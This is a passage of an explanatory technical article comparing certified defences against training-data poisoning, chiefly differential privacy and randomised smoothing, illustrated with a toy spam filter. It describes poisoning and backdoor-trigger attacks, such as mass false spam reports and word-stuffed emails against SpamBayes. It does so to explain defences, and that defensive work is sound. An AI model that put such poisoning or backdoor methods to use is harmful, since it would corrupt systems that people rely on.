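# Certificates against data poisoning: differential privacy, randomised smoothing, majority vote, run-off election and abstract interpretation compared

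## What does a certificate against data poisoning promise?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack, known or unknown, can alter a stated property of the trained model by making up to a given number of changes to the training data. The property is usually the model's prediction on one particular input. Five families of methods produce such proofs, and they differ in the attacks they cover, the models they suit, the certainty they offer and the computation they need.

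Spam filters are a natural target, because they learn from messages and reports that anyone can send. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to skew its filter. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, counted at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

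Suppose a toy spam filter judges any message containing the word "prize" by past user reports on such messages. It follows the more common report and treats a tie as spam. With 30 reports of "spam" and 20 of "not spam", a new "prize" message goes to the spam folder. If a spammer opens eleven accounts and files a "not spam" report from each, "not spam" leads 31 to 30 and the message reaches the inbox.

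The same kind of attack works on real filters, which weigh thousands of words at once. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, using emails full of ordinary English words. After training on these emails as spam, SpamBayes counted ordinary words as signs of spam and kept legitimate mail out of the inbox. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

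A filter that has been adjusted until the known attacks fail may still fail against a new one, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) explained in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, compared the field's history to a game of cat and mouse in which stronger attacks quickly break each defence. For example, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented attacks that break sanitization defences, which remove suspicious examples before training.

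The proof for the toy filter is short. Adding or removing a report changes the margin between 30 and 20 by at most one. Ten changes can at worst produce a tie, which the filter treats as spam, so the spammer can't get the message through with any ten insertions or deletions.

### What the attacker may change

That proof covers ten insertions or deletions and nothing else. Every certificate likewise depends on a list of permitted changes and a rule for counting them. In the table, "features" are the content of an example, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an image, and the "label" is the answer attached to that example.

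| Attack | What the attacker does | Cost in symmetric difference | Cost in replacement count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a training example | 1 | Not permitted |
| Deletion | Removes a training example | 1 | Not permitted |
| Arbitrary replacement | Swaps an example for any other | 2 | 1 |
| Label flipping | Changes the label and leaves the features alone | 2 | 1 |
| Bounded feature change | Alters the features by no more than a fixed amount | 2 | 1 |
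| Backdoor | Poisons training data in one of these ways and also places a trigger in the test input | As for the training changes used | As for the training changes used |

Insertion is often the easiest of these for an outsider. Steinhardt and colleagues considered only attackers who insert data, reasoning that systems constantly collect new reviews and user feedback, whereas altering stored data requires breaking into the system.

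A limit on feature changes requires a way to measure their size. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter up to *n* examples, moving each feature by at most ε. In this model, label flipping is the special case in which ε is zero and only labels change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of altered examples, the size of each feature change, the size of each label change, and the size of the change to the test input.

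The last of those limits matters for backdoors. A spammer could send harmless messages containing an odd string of characters, report them all as "not spam", and later put the same string into real spam. The filter works normally on everyone else's mail, so people have little reason to look for the fault. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a certificate that covers only training data still helps here, provided that the string, or trigger, would not fool a model trained on clean data. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction on the triggered message matches the one the clean model would have made, so it doesn't help if the trigger fools the clean model too.

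A certificate doesn't depend on keeping the defence secret. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model and every setting of the training run. The proof still holds because it covers every permitted version of the dataset, including whichever one this attacker would choose.

### Counting the changes

The symmetric difference between two datasets *A* and *B* is the number of examples that belong to one of them and not to the other:

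|(A ∖ B) ∪ (B ∖ A)|

The size of the symmetric difference between datasets *A* and *B* is the number of insertions and deletions that turn *A* into *B*. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures attacks this way and notes that distorting an example or flipping its label counts as two changes, a deletion of the old version and an insertion of the new one. The replacement count treats this as one change and holds the size of the dataset fixed.

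Halving a radius in symmetric difference and rounding down gives the radius in replacements, so radii of 44 and 45 both cover 22 arbitrary replacements. Likewise, the toy filter tolerates ten insertions or deletions but only five flips, because turning a "spam" report into a "not spam" report moves the margin by two. Five flips bring the count to 25 each, which is still spam under the tie rule, and a sixth lets the message through.

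The reverse conversion works only if the dataset stays the same size. A proof that covers 22 replacements also covers 22 deletions matched by 22 insertions, a symmetric difference of 44. It does not cover even one unmatched insertion, because that would make the dataset larger.

Mixing up the units can badly distort a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against 9 insertions or deletions with one method. With another, which assumes the attacker cannot change the images, they certified at least half against 392 label flips. The first guarantee covers 4 label flips.

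Published definitions also need careful reading. The "certificate" of Rezaei and colleagues guarantees the prediction for any symmetric difference strictly below the stated number, so the radius is that number minus one. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) limits the attacker by symmetric difference, which counts a modification as two changes, but also lists additions, deletions and modifications as single changes. The number of modifications it covers is therefore ambiguous by up to a factor of two.

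Neither count includes the size of each poisoned example. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as the whole original training set. A certificate against 204 arbitrary insertions would have to hold for emails that long too.

### What a certified radius means

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of changes for which the proof shows that the prediction stays the same. Write *f*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) for the prediction on input *x* after training on dataset *D*. A radius of *r* then means that

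*f*<sub>D′</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) for every dataset *D′* that differs from *D* by at most *r* changes.

This certificate is pointwise, meaning it applies to the prediction on a single test input, and the radius may be quite different for another input. Some methods give a certificate that is certain to hold, while others give one with a small stated chance of error.

A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. The argument about the toy filter is both, since ten insertions or deletions always fail and eleven can succeed. Real learning algorithms rarely allow such exactness. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) counts the datasets that would need retraining to check every possibility. There are 92 for 13 training examples of which the attacker may have contributed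 up to two, and about 10<sup>23</sup> for 1,000 examples of which the attacker may have contributed up to ten. Practical methods take shortcuts that can miss true guarantees but never certify false ones, and the paper calls its own method "sound but necessarily incomplete". A low radius from such a method may therefore reflect a loose proof, and is not evidence that an attack exists.

Researchers summarise a whole model by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given size. If a model classifies eight of ten test messages correctly, and six of those eight have a radius of 10 or more, its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at 10 changes is 60%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, one model that Levine and Feizi trained had an accuracy of 95.85% without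 any attack and a certified accuracy of 50% at 448 insertions or deletions. Certified accuracy is pessimistic in that it allows the attacker a different set of changes for each test input, up to the full number, while a real attacker has to poison the training set once for all test inputs.

A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction as well as a right one; only certified accuracy depends on correctness. If the "prize" message is a genuine letter from a literary foundation, the toy filter still sends it to the spam folder, and the certificate shows that adding or removing ten reports would not have changed that.

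The training data may also be poisoned before anyone computes a certificate. Drews and colleagues treat this as the standard case, in which somebody suspects that an attacker contributed ten training examples but does not know which. If the prediction stays the same for every dataset made by removing ten examples, it is also the prediction that the clean data would have given, because the clean dataset is one of those. The same reasoning applies to any certificate that also permits the reverse of each change it permits, because the distance between the clean and poisoned datasets is then the same in both directions.

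If an attack succeeds with *k* changes, any sound certificate for the resulting verdict must therefore have a radius smaller than *k*. After the eleven fake reports, the toy filter stands at 31 to 30. One deletion would restore the old verdict, so the certified radius of the new verdict is zero. The certificate does not show how many changes the attacker made, so the defender has to estimate that number from other evidence. If it exceeds the certified radius, there is no guarantee.

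### One prediction or the average

Early work on certificates aimed at something different. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average test loss, a measure of error over all the inputs a model is likely to meet. In their set-up there are *n* clean examples, the attacker inserts ε*n* poisoned ones, and the defender discards every example outside a "feasible set" *F* (for instance, those too far from the centre of their class) before training on the rest. The bound is

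U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in *F*)

where θ can be any model of the chosen type. The defender's trained model has, by construction, the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so it does at least as well there as θ does. θ's own total, divided by *n*, cannot exceed U(θ), because each poisoned point costs at most the largest loss available in *F*. And since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean part alone is no greater than its total. An algorithm then searches for the θ that makes U(θ) smallest.

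This argument relies on two approximations, that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on test data and that the filter removes little important clean data. Under these approximations, a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s had a test error of at most 7% after the attacker added 30% poisoned data, provided the filter knew the true class centres. The worst attack tried reached 4%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and raise the error to 40%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter knew the true centres.

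A 7% bound on average error doesn't identify which inputs the model may get wrong. Liu and colleagues object to statistical guarantees in general on these grounds, because a motivated attacker can still force a mistake on one chosen input, which is all a spammer with one valuable message needs. A pointwise certificate addresses this problem for each input it covers. It also doesn't require test data to resemble training data, whereas Levine and Feizi note that average guarantees do. An average bound is still useful because it applies to inputs nobody has seen yet. However, Steinhardt and colleagues offered theirs for assessing defences at the design stage, and computing it requires clean data, which the operator of a deployed filter presumably lacks.

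### Five routes to a proof

Differential privacy was first developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It adds random noise during training so that any one example can change the probability of each outcome only slightly, and a prediction with a large enough lead survives several such changes. Randomised smoothing trains on many randomly altered versions of the training set and returns the most common prediction. A few changes to the original set have only a limited effect on how often each prediction occurs. A majority vote splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each, so inserting or deleting an example changes at most one vote. A run-off election adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, so models that voted for other classes in the first round also affect the result. Abstract interpretation, a technique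 from software verification, analyses the learning algorithm on all permitted versions of the training set at once by tracking ranges of values instead of single values. It certifies a prediction when every model within those ranges would agree on it.

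## How does differential privacy limit the effect of poisoned data?

The random noise in differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The model therefore reveals little about any one person in the training data, and a single poisoned example can do little damage.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this observation into a theorem. They start from the standard definition. A randomised learner *M* takes a dataset *D*, draws some random noise and returns a model *M*(*D*). It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one example and every set *S* of possible models,

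Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The probabilities come from the noise alone. The parameter ε (not the ε that limits feature changes) limits the factor by which one example can multiply a probability. This factor is at most 1.105 when ε is 0.1 and 2.718 when ε is 1. δ is a small extra allowance, such as one in 100,000. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

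The toy spam filter becomes differentially private if it adds a random number to the margin between "spam" and "not spam" reports. Suppose this number comes from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup> with each unit of distance from zero. One inserted or deleted report moves the margin by one, so it changes the density of the noisy margin at any point by at most that factor, which makes ε 0.1. With a margin of ten, the "prize" message has an 81.6% chance of going to the spam folder. One more "not spam" report raises its chance of reaching the inbox from 18.4% to 20.3%, a factor of 1.105.

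The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which the extra example is the most harmful one an attacker could write. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything except the outcome of the random draw. If neighbouring datasets differ by one insertion or deletion, the resulting radius counts insertions and deletions (the symmetric difference). If they differ by one replacement, it counts replacements.

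### How much an attacker can gain

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's aim with a cost *C*(θ), which is low when the model θ does what the attacker wants. Because training is random, the attacker tries to lower the expected cost *J*(*D*), the average of *C* over the noise. Their theorem says that if the learner is ε-differentially private, *C* is never negative and the attacker changes at most *k* examples, then

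*J*(poisoned) ≥ e<sup>−kε</sup> *J*(clean).

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the clean and poisoned datasets differ by one example. For any level *a*, take the set of models whose cost exceeds *a*. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability of this set under the clean data is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its probability under the poisoned data.
2. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all levels *a* from zero upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds *a*. Integrating both sides of the inequality therefore gives *J*(clean) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> *J*(poisoned).
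3. Now change *k* examples one at a time. Each change can shrink the expected cost by at most another factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, which gives the theorem.

Dividing the cost by τ therefore takes at least (1/ε) ln τ changes, rounded up. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, cutting the cost tenfold takes at least 3 changes when ε is 1 and 24 when ε is 0.1.

Some attackers want to increase a quantity, such as the model's error. For these, Ma and colleagues set the cost to minus that quantity, and the same argument shows that *k* changes can multiply the quantity by at most e<sup>kε</sup>. If a learner with ε = 0.1 has an expected error of 5%, ten changes can raise it to at most 13.6%.

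A positive δ weakens these results. One changed example may then have any effect at all with probability δ, and if costs had no upper limit, even a very rare model could account for most of the average. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the cost never exceeds some maximum *C̄*, and their lower limit becomes

*J*(poisoned) ≥ e<sup>−kε</sup> (*J*(clean) + *c*) − *c*, where *c* = *C̄*δ / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1),

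or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Under pure differential privacy no number of changes can bring a positive expected cost down to zero. With δ above zero, the theorem no longer rules this out once *k* is large enough. Take ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, a maximum cost of 1 and a clean cost of 0.5. A tenfold cut still takes at least 24 changes, but from 86 changes onwards the theorem gives no protection.

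These bounds apply to averages over the noise. Suppose the cost is 1 when the noisy toy filter blocks the spammer's message and 0 when it lets it through, so the expected cost is the 81.6% chance of blocking it. After ten changes, the theorem guarantees that the chance of blocking is still at least 30%. This limits the attacker, but because 30% is below half, it doesn't establish which verdict is now more likely.

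### Training a neural network privately

The learners that Ma and colleagues studied add noise once. Output perturbation adds it to the parameters of the finished model, and objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. Both were applied to simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model through many small adjustments. Each adjustment relies on gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the error on an example would change if each parameter changed. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, writes step *i* as

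θ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i−1</sub> − η ( Σ<sub>d ∈ D<sub>i</sub></sub> clip(*g*<sub>d</sub>, *L*) + ξ<sub>i</sub> ).

In words:

1. Draw a random batch *D*<sub>i</sub>, including each training example independently with probability *q*.
2. Compute the gradient *g*<sub>d</sub> of every example *d* in the batch. Shorten any gradient longer than *L* to length *L*, keeping its direction. This is called clipping.
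3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise ξ<sub>i</sub> with a standard deviation of σ*L* to every coordinate.
4. Move the parameters θ against this noisy sum, scaled by the step size η.

Clipping prevents any one example from shifting the sum by more than *L*, however extreme its content. The same limit applies to a short email and to an attack email with thousands of words, like those that disabled SpamBayes. The noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect, and random sampling keeps any one example out of most steps.

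In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) used batches of about 128 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so *q* was 0.00256. Eight passes over the data take about 3,125 steps, and each image is used in about eight of them. Every step uses up some privacy, so longer training gives a weaker guarantee.

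The analysis has to match the training code. Many programs use batches of a fixed size, so a poisoned example that enters a batch also pushes a clean one out. Ganesh shows that each such swap can shift the sum of clipped gradients by up to 2*L*. Clipping also requires each gradient to come from a single example. Layers that normalise values across the whole batch violate this requirement, so Saxena and colleagues froze them. They also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, so their guarantee covers poison in the CIFAR-10 images but not in ImageNet.

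### Certifying a single prediction

Any calculation on the output of a private algorithm keeps the same guarantee, because the definition covers every set *S* of outputs, including the set of models that predict class 1 on input *x*. Liu and colleagues used this to certify individual predictions, and say they were the first to do so with differential privacy.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a freshly trained model predicts the leading class on *x*, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The defence returns the leading class. Under pure differential privacy, *k* changes to the training data can reduce the first probability to no less than e<sup>−kε</sup> *p*<sub>1</sub> and can raise that of any other class to no more than e<sup>kε</sup> *p*<sub>2</sub>. The prediction therefore stays the same if

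e<sup>−kε</sup> *p*<sub>1</sub> > e<sup>kε</sup> *p*<sub>2</sub>, or equivalently *k* < ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>) / (2ε).

With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this certifies 10 changes. After 10 changes, the leading class still has a probability of at least 0.331 and the runner-up has at most 0.272. After 11, the lower limit for the leading class falls below the upper limit for the runner-up.

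This condition is safe but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities add up to one. If the runner-up starts at 0.1 and is the only alternative, sixteen changes can raise it to at most 0.495, which leaves the leading class with more than half. The same privacy guarantee therefore certifies a radius of 16. In the noisy toy filter, the first condition certifies 7 changes, and the condition that uses this fact certifies 9. Nine is the exact limit, because a tenth "not spam" report would make the two verdicts equally likely.

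The certificate applies to the most probable prediction, which a single training run is not enough to determine. Liu and colleagues therefore trained 1,000 models on MNIST, with fresh noise each time, and counted their predictions. From the counts they computed a statistical lower limit for *p*<sub>1</sub> and an upper limit for *p*<sub>2</sub>, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. They also tried averaging the models' scores for each class instead of counting each model's top-scoring class. Averaging gave larger radii than counting for inputs on which the models were very confident, but smaller radii for those on which they were moderately confident.

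### When several poisoned examples share a batch

Group privacy extends a privacy guarantee from one changed example to several. Under pure differential privacy, this only requires multiplying ε by the number of changes, as in the proof above. For positive δ, Ganesh quotes the general rule that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one example becomes a (*k*ε, *k*e<sup>kε</sup>δ) guarantee for *k* examples.

This rule holds for every private algorithm, so it does not use any details of how DP-SGD works. The second term also grows exponentially, so the δ for one example has to be extremely small. Ganesh gives a case with 2,000 steps, *q* = 0.01, σ = 1 and a target δ of one in a million, in which Google's TensorFlow Privacy software returned an infinite ε, and therefore no certificate, for any group of nine or more.

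Liu and colleagues looked for a better rule specific to DP-SGD. They measured privacy with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is convenient because its values simply add up over training steps. For distributions with densities *P* and *Q* and an order α greater than 1, it is

*D*<sub>α</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = (1/(α − 1)) ln ∫ *Q*(*x*) (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))<sup>α</sup> d*x*.

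Write SG(α, *q*, σ) for the known limit on this divergence when one example changes, the sampling rate is *q* and the noise level is σ. The theorem of Liu and colleagues says that for up to *r* changes

*D*<sub>α</sub>(*M*(*D*) ‖ *M*(*D′*)) ≤ SG(α, 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>r</sup>, σ).

The new sampling rate, 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>r</sup>, is the probability that a batch contains at least one of the *r* poisoned examples. The noise level stays at σ, as though several poisoned examples in a batch had no more effect than one.

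Saxena and colleagues reported in May 2026 that this step is an error. The proof relies on a result that requires the sum of gradients to shift by at most one clipping length when up to *r* examples change. Clipping ensures this only when a single example changes. If *r* poisoned examples are in the same batch and their gradients point the same way, the sum shifts *r* times as far.

A simple case shows that the formula is false, so no better proof could establish it. If *q* = 1, every step uses all the data, and 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>r</sup> equals 1 for every *r*. The formula then gives the same limit for a thousand changed examples as for one. But a thousand aligned gradients shift the sum a thousand times as far as one does, and the Rényi divergence between two equally wide Gaussian distributions grows with the square of the distance between them.

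In their appendix, Saxena and colleagues correct the limit to

SG(α, 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>r</sup>, σ/*r*).

Dividing the noise by *r* has the same effect as making the shift *r* times larger. This is very cautious, because it treats every batch with any poison in it as if it contained all *r* poisoned examples. An exact analysis counts how many are in each batch. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) pointed out that this number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Ganesh proved in 2024 that the binomial count gives the correct worst case when the changes are all additions or all removals.

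The table applies the three analyses to 100 added examples with *q* = 0.00256. Shifts are in units of the clipping length *L*.

| Analysis | Chance that a batch contains poison | Assumed shift in such a batch | Average shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 22.6% | 1 | 0.226 |
| Corrected Rényi limit of Saxena and colleagues | 22.6% | 100 | 22.6 |
| Binomial count (Ganesh) | 22.6% | The number of poisoned examples present | 0.256 |

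The average is only a rough guide to the divergence, but it shows the direction of each error. The original formula understates the shift by about 12% here, because only 2.7% of batches contain two or more poisoned examples. This error increases as *r* or *q* grows. The corrected limit is valid but overstates the average shift by a factor of almost 90, because the chance that all 100 examples fall in one batch is about 10<sup>−259</sup>.

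The radii that Liu and colleagues computed with this theorem are therefore unproven, as is their claim to have more than doubled earlier certificates, though some of the radii may still be correct. The condition for certifying a single prediction is unaffected, because it works with any correct group-privacy limit.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. Rose and Oprea, reviewing earlier work in October 2026, credit them with improving the group-privacy analysis but do not mention the problem. The example with *q* = 1 is easy to check by hand, so the case for the correction doesn't depend on a reply.

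### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues also offer a replacement that avoids the Rényi divergence. An algorithm satisfies the definition of differential privacy for many pairs (ε, δ), with a smaller δ for each larger ε. The privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest δ that works for each ε. For a single step of DP-SGD on the full dataset with σ = 3 and one added example, the profile includes the pairs (0, 0.132), (0.5, 0.012) and (1, 0.0002). Each pair describes the step only partly, and a certificate can use whichever works best.

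Rearranging the definition of differential privacy shows that, after poisoning, the leading class has a probability of at least e<sup>−ε</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub> − δ(ε)). This holds for every ε, so the defender may pick the ε that gives the highest value. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the probability that the model does not predict the runner-up, which starts at 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>. The leading class is certain to stay ahead if the two limits add up to more than one:

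max<sub>ε</sub> e<sup>−ε</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub> − δ(ε)) + max<sub>ε</sub> e<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − δ(ε)) > 1.

Here ε may also be negative, which brings in the argument that raised the radius from 10 to 16 in the earlier example.

Saxena and colleagues obtain the profile for a whole training run from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome is under one dataset than under the other. Because losses add up across steps, software can combine the distributions of the loss at each step into one for the full run and use it to compute an upper limit on the profile. They extend the certificate to backdoor attacks by including noise added to the test input in the same accounting.

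What remains is to describe the worst attack in a single step. An attacker with a budget of *R* insertions and deletions might make *r*<sub>+</sub> additions and *r*<sub>−</sub> removals, with *r*<sub>+</sub> + *r*<sub>−</sub> = *R*. Ganesh's result covers only the two extremes, and the proof of the corrected Rényi limit likewise writes out only additions alone and removals alone. For each exact split, Saxena and colleagues use a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the two real training steps:

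*P* = Σ<sub>i</sub> Binom(*i*; *r*<sub>−</sub>, *q*) · *N*(*i*, σ²)

*Q* = Σ<sub>j</sub> Binom(*j*; *r*<sub>+</sub>, *q*) · *N*(−*j*, σ²)

Binom(*i*; *r*<sub>−</sub>, *q*) is the probability that a batch from the original data contains *i* of the examples that the attacker removes, and *N*(*i*, σ²) is Gaussian noise centred on *i*. *Q* describes a batch from the poisoned data in the same way, with *j* added examples. Together, the two distributions represent the worst case, in which the removed examples all pull in one direction and the added examples all pull in the opposite direction.

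Checking each split separately gives a tighter bound than using a single profile for "up to *R* changes", because the single profile must use the worst split's δ at each ε. Suppose that in a problem with two classes, one choice of ε guarantees the leading class a probability of 0.60 against additions but only 0.45 against removals, while another guarantees 0.45 and 0.60. Separate checks can use a different ε for each split, so the leading class keeps at least 0.60 in both cases. With a single profile, both choices guarantee only 0.45, and the certificate fails. This bound is too pessimistic because an attacker can use only one split, so no possible attack corresponds to the lower figure. Saxena and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they compared the two approaches for 100 changes.

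This approach requires *R* + 1 separate checks, but its certificate for additions and removals is tight, meaning that no method that uses only *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and the noise process can certify more. It also certified more on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the corrected Rényi limit.

A rough calculation shows the approximate size of these radii. Saxena and colleagues observe that when the noise is large and the sampling rate small, a step behaves almost like one on the full data with noise σ/*q*. For their CIFAR-10 settings, that is 3/0.00256, or about 1,172 clipping lengths. *R* changes shift each step by up to *R* clipping lengths, or *R*/1,172 standard deviations. Over 3,125 steps, this grows by the square root of the number of steps, about 56, to a total of about 0.048*R* standard deviations. A class with a probability of 0.9 keeps its majority while the shift is below 1.28 standard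 deviations, so the radius is about 26 insertions or deletions. An actual certificate requires the full numerical calculation.

Even a tight certificate of this kind may understate how much poisoned data DP-SGD can withstand. The accounting assumes that an observer sees the model after every step. This matters for privacy but not for poisoning, because only the finished model makes predictions. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* gives a small example with linear losses in which the usual step-by-step accounting proves an ε of 0.806, while analysing only the final model proves 0.291 for the same δ.

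## How does adding randomness to the training set give a certificate?

Differential privacy adds random noise inside the learning algorithm, whereas randomised smoothing randomises the training set. Smoothing trains a base model on each of many random versions of the training set and returns the most common prediction. The method works with any learning algorithm, because the proof depends only on how the random versions are generated and how often the base models predict each class.

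Suppose the toy spam filter draws three of its 50 reports at random, allowing repeats, and follows the majority of the three. With 30 reports of "spam" and 20 of "not spam", 64.8% of possible draws favour "spam", so the smoothed filter sends the "prize" message to the spam folder. Now a spammer rewrites two of the 50 reports. 88.5% of the draws contain only untouched reports, so their results don't change. Even if the other 11.5% all switched from "spam" to "not spam", 53.3% of draws would still favour "spam", so rewriting two reports can't change the filter's verdict.

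Researchers first used smoothing to protect trained classifiers against small changes to a test image, by classifying many noisy copies of the image and taking the most frequent prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that the theory holds for any function, not just a classifier. They applied it to the whole procedure of training a model and using it to classify a test input, so that adding noise to the training set protects the prediction against changes to that set.

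### Why similar datasets produce similar votes

Let *P* be the distribution of random versions of the clean dataset *D*, and *Q* the distribution of random versions of the poisoned dataset *D′*. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of versions:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>S</sub> |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|.

One such set contains every version that leads to a prediction of class 1 on input *x*. Its probability is the vote share of class 1, so poisoning can't move this share by more than TV(*P*, *Q*). The same applies to every other class. If the leading class has a share of *p*<sub>1</sub> on the clean data and the runner-up has *p*<sub>2</sub>, the leader keeps at least *p*<sub>1</sub> − TV and the runner-up gets at most *p*<sub>2</sub> + TV. The prediction therefore stays the same if

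*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> > 2 TV(*P*, *Q*).

This condition is always safe, but it can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the defender flips every label in a two-class training set with probability 0.4 before training, and the attacker has changed one label from "spam" to "not spam". After the random flips, this label is "spam" with probability 0.6 if the data is clean and 0.4 if it is poisoned. Everything else has the same distribution, so the total variation distance is 0.2. If the leading class has 70% of the vote, the condition fails, because 0.7 − 0.2 is exactly one half, not more.

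But a learner loses the full 0.2 only if it votes for the leading class exactly when the label is "spam", which gives that class only 60% of the clean vote. For a 70% share, the learner must also vote for the leading class in some versions where the label is "not spam". Together, these versions have a clean probability of 0.1, and poisoning makes them 1.5 times as likely. After the attack, the leading class therefore has at least 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the vote, so the prediction does not change. By the same argument, any clean share above two thirds is enough, whereas the total variation condition requires more than 70%.

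The general form of this argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. In the worst case for the leading class, the versions of the training set assigned to it are those with the highest ratio of probability under *P* to probability under *Q*, taken in descending order until their total probability under *P* reaches *p*<sub>1</sub>. No other choice with the same clean share has a lower share under *Q*, because swapping any of these versions for ones further down the order with the same total probability under *P* adds at least as much probability under *Q* as it removes. The worst case for the runner-up takes the versions with the lowest ratios first.

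This is the tightest bound that uses the vote shares alone, because a learner that could be anything could vote exactly as in this worst case. Rose and Oprea trace how the bounds improved in smoothing for test images. Guarantees taken from differential privacy gave valid but loose radii, the Rényi divergence gave better ones, and hypothesis testing gave the first optimal ones in 2019. They also note that the privacy profile contains the information needed for the optimal bound. The total variation distance is the value of that profile at ε = 0.

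### Flipping labels at random

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out the full method for label flipping. The defender flips each training label independently with probability *q*, and the certificate covers an attacker who has flipped up to *r* labels, where *r* counts replacements.

To get a simple formula, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the difference between the clean and poisoned distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Labels that the attacker left alone contribute nothing. Each label that the attacker flipped contributes

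(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*),

and the contributions add up because the defender's flips are independent. Turning datasets into votes cannot increase the divergence. To bring the leading class in a two-class problem from a share of *p* down to one half, an attack therefore has to create at least the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, which is −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). Comparing the two gives the certificate:

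*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))), rounded down.

With *q* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius is 19 flips. With *q* = 0.1 and the same *p*, the radius is zero, because one attacked label changes the distribution of the noisy labels much more when the defender flips few of them. For a single flip at *q* = 0.4, the formula requires a vote share of at least 69.4%, which is close to the 70% from total variation and above the two thirds from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe the tight version, which certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote but can take much longer to compute.

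The formula requires a lower bound on *p*. Sampling many sets of flipped labels and training a classifier on each could provide one, but Rosenfeld (2020) explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that a meaningful bound would require training thousands of classifiers from scratch. A large radius would require far more. At *q* = 0.3, the formula certifies 100 flips only if the losing class has a probability below about 10<sup>−30</sup>, which no feasible number of samples can establish.

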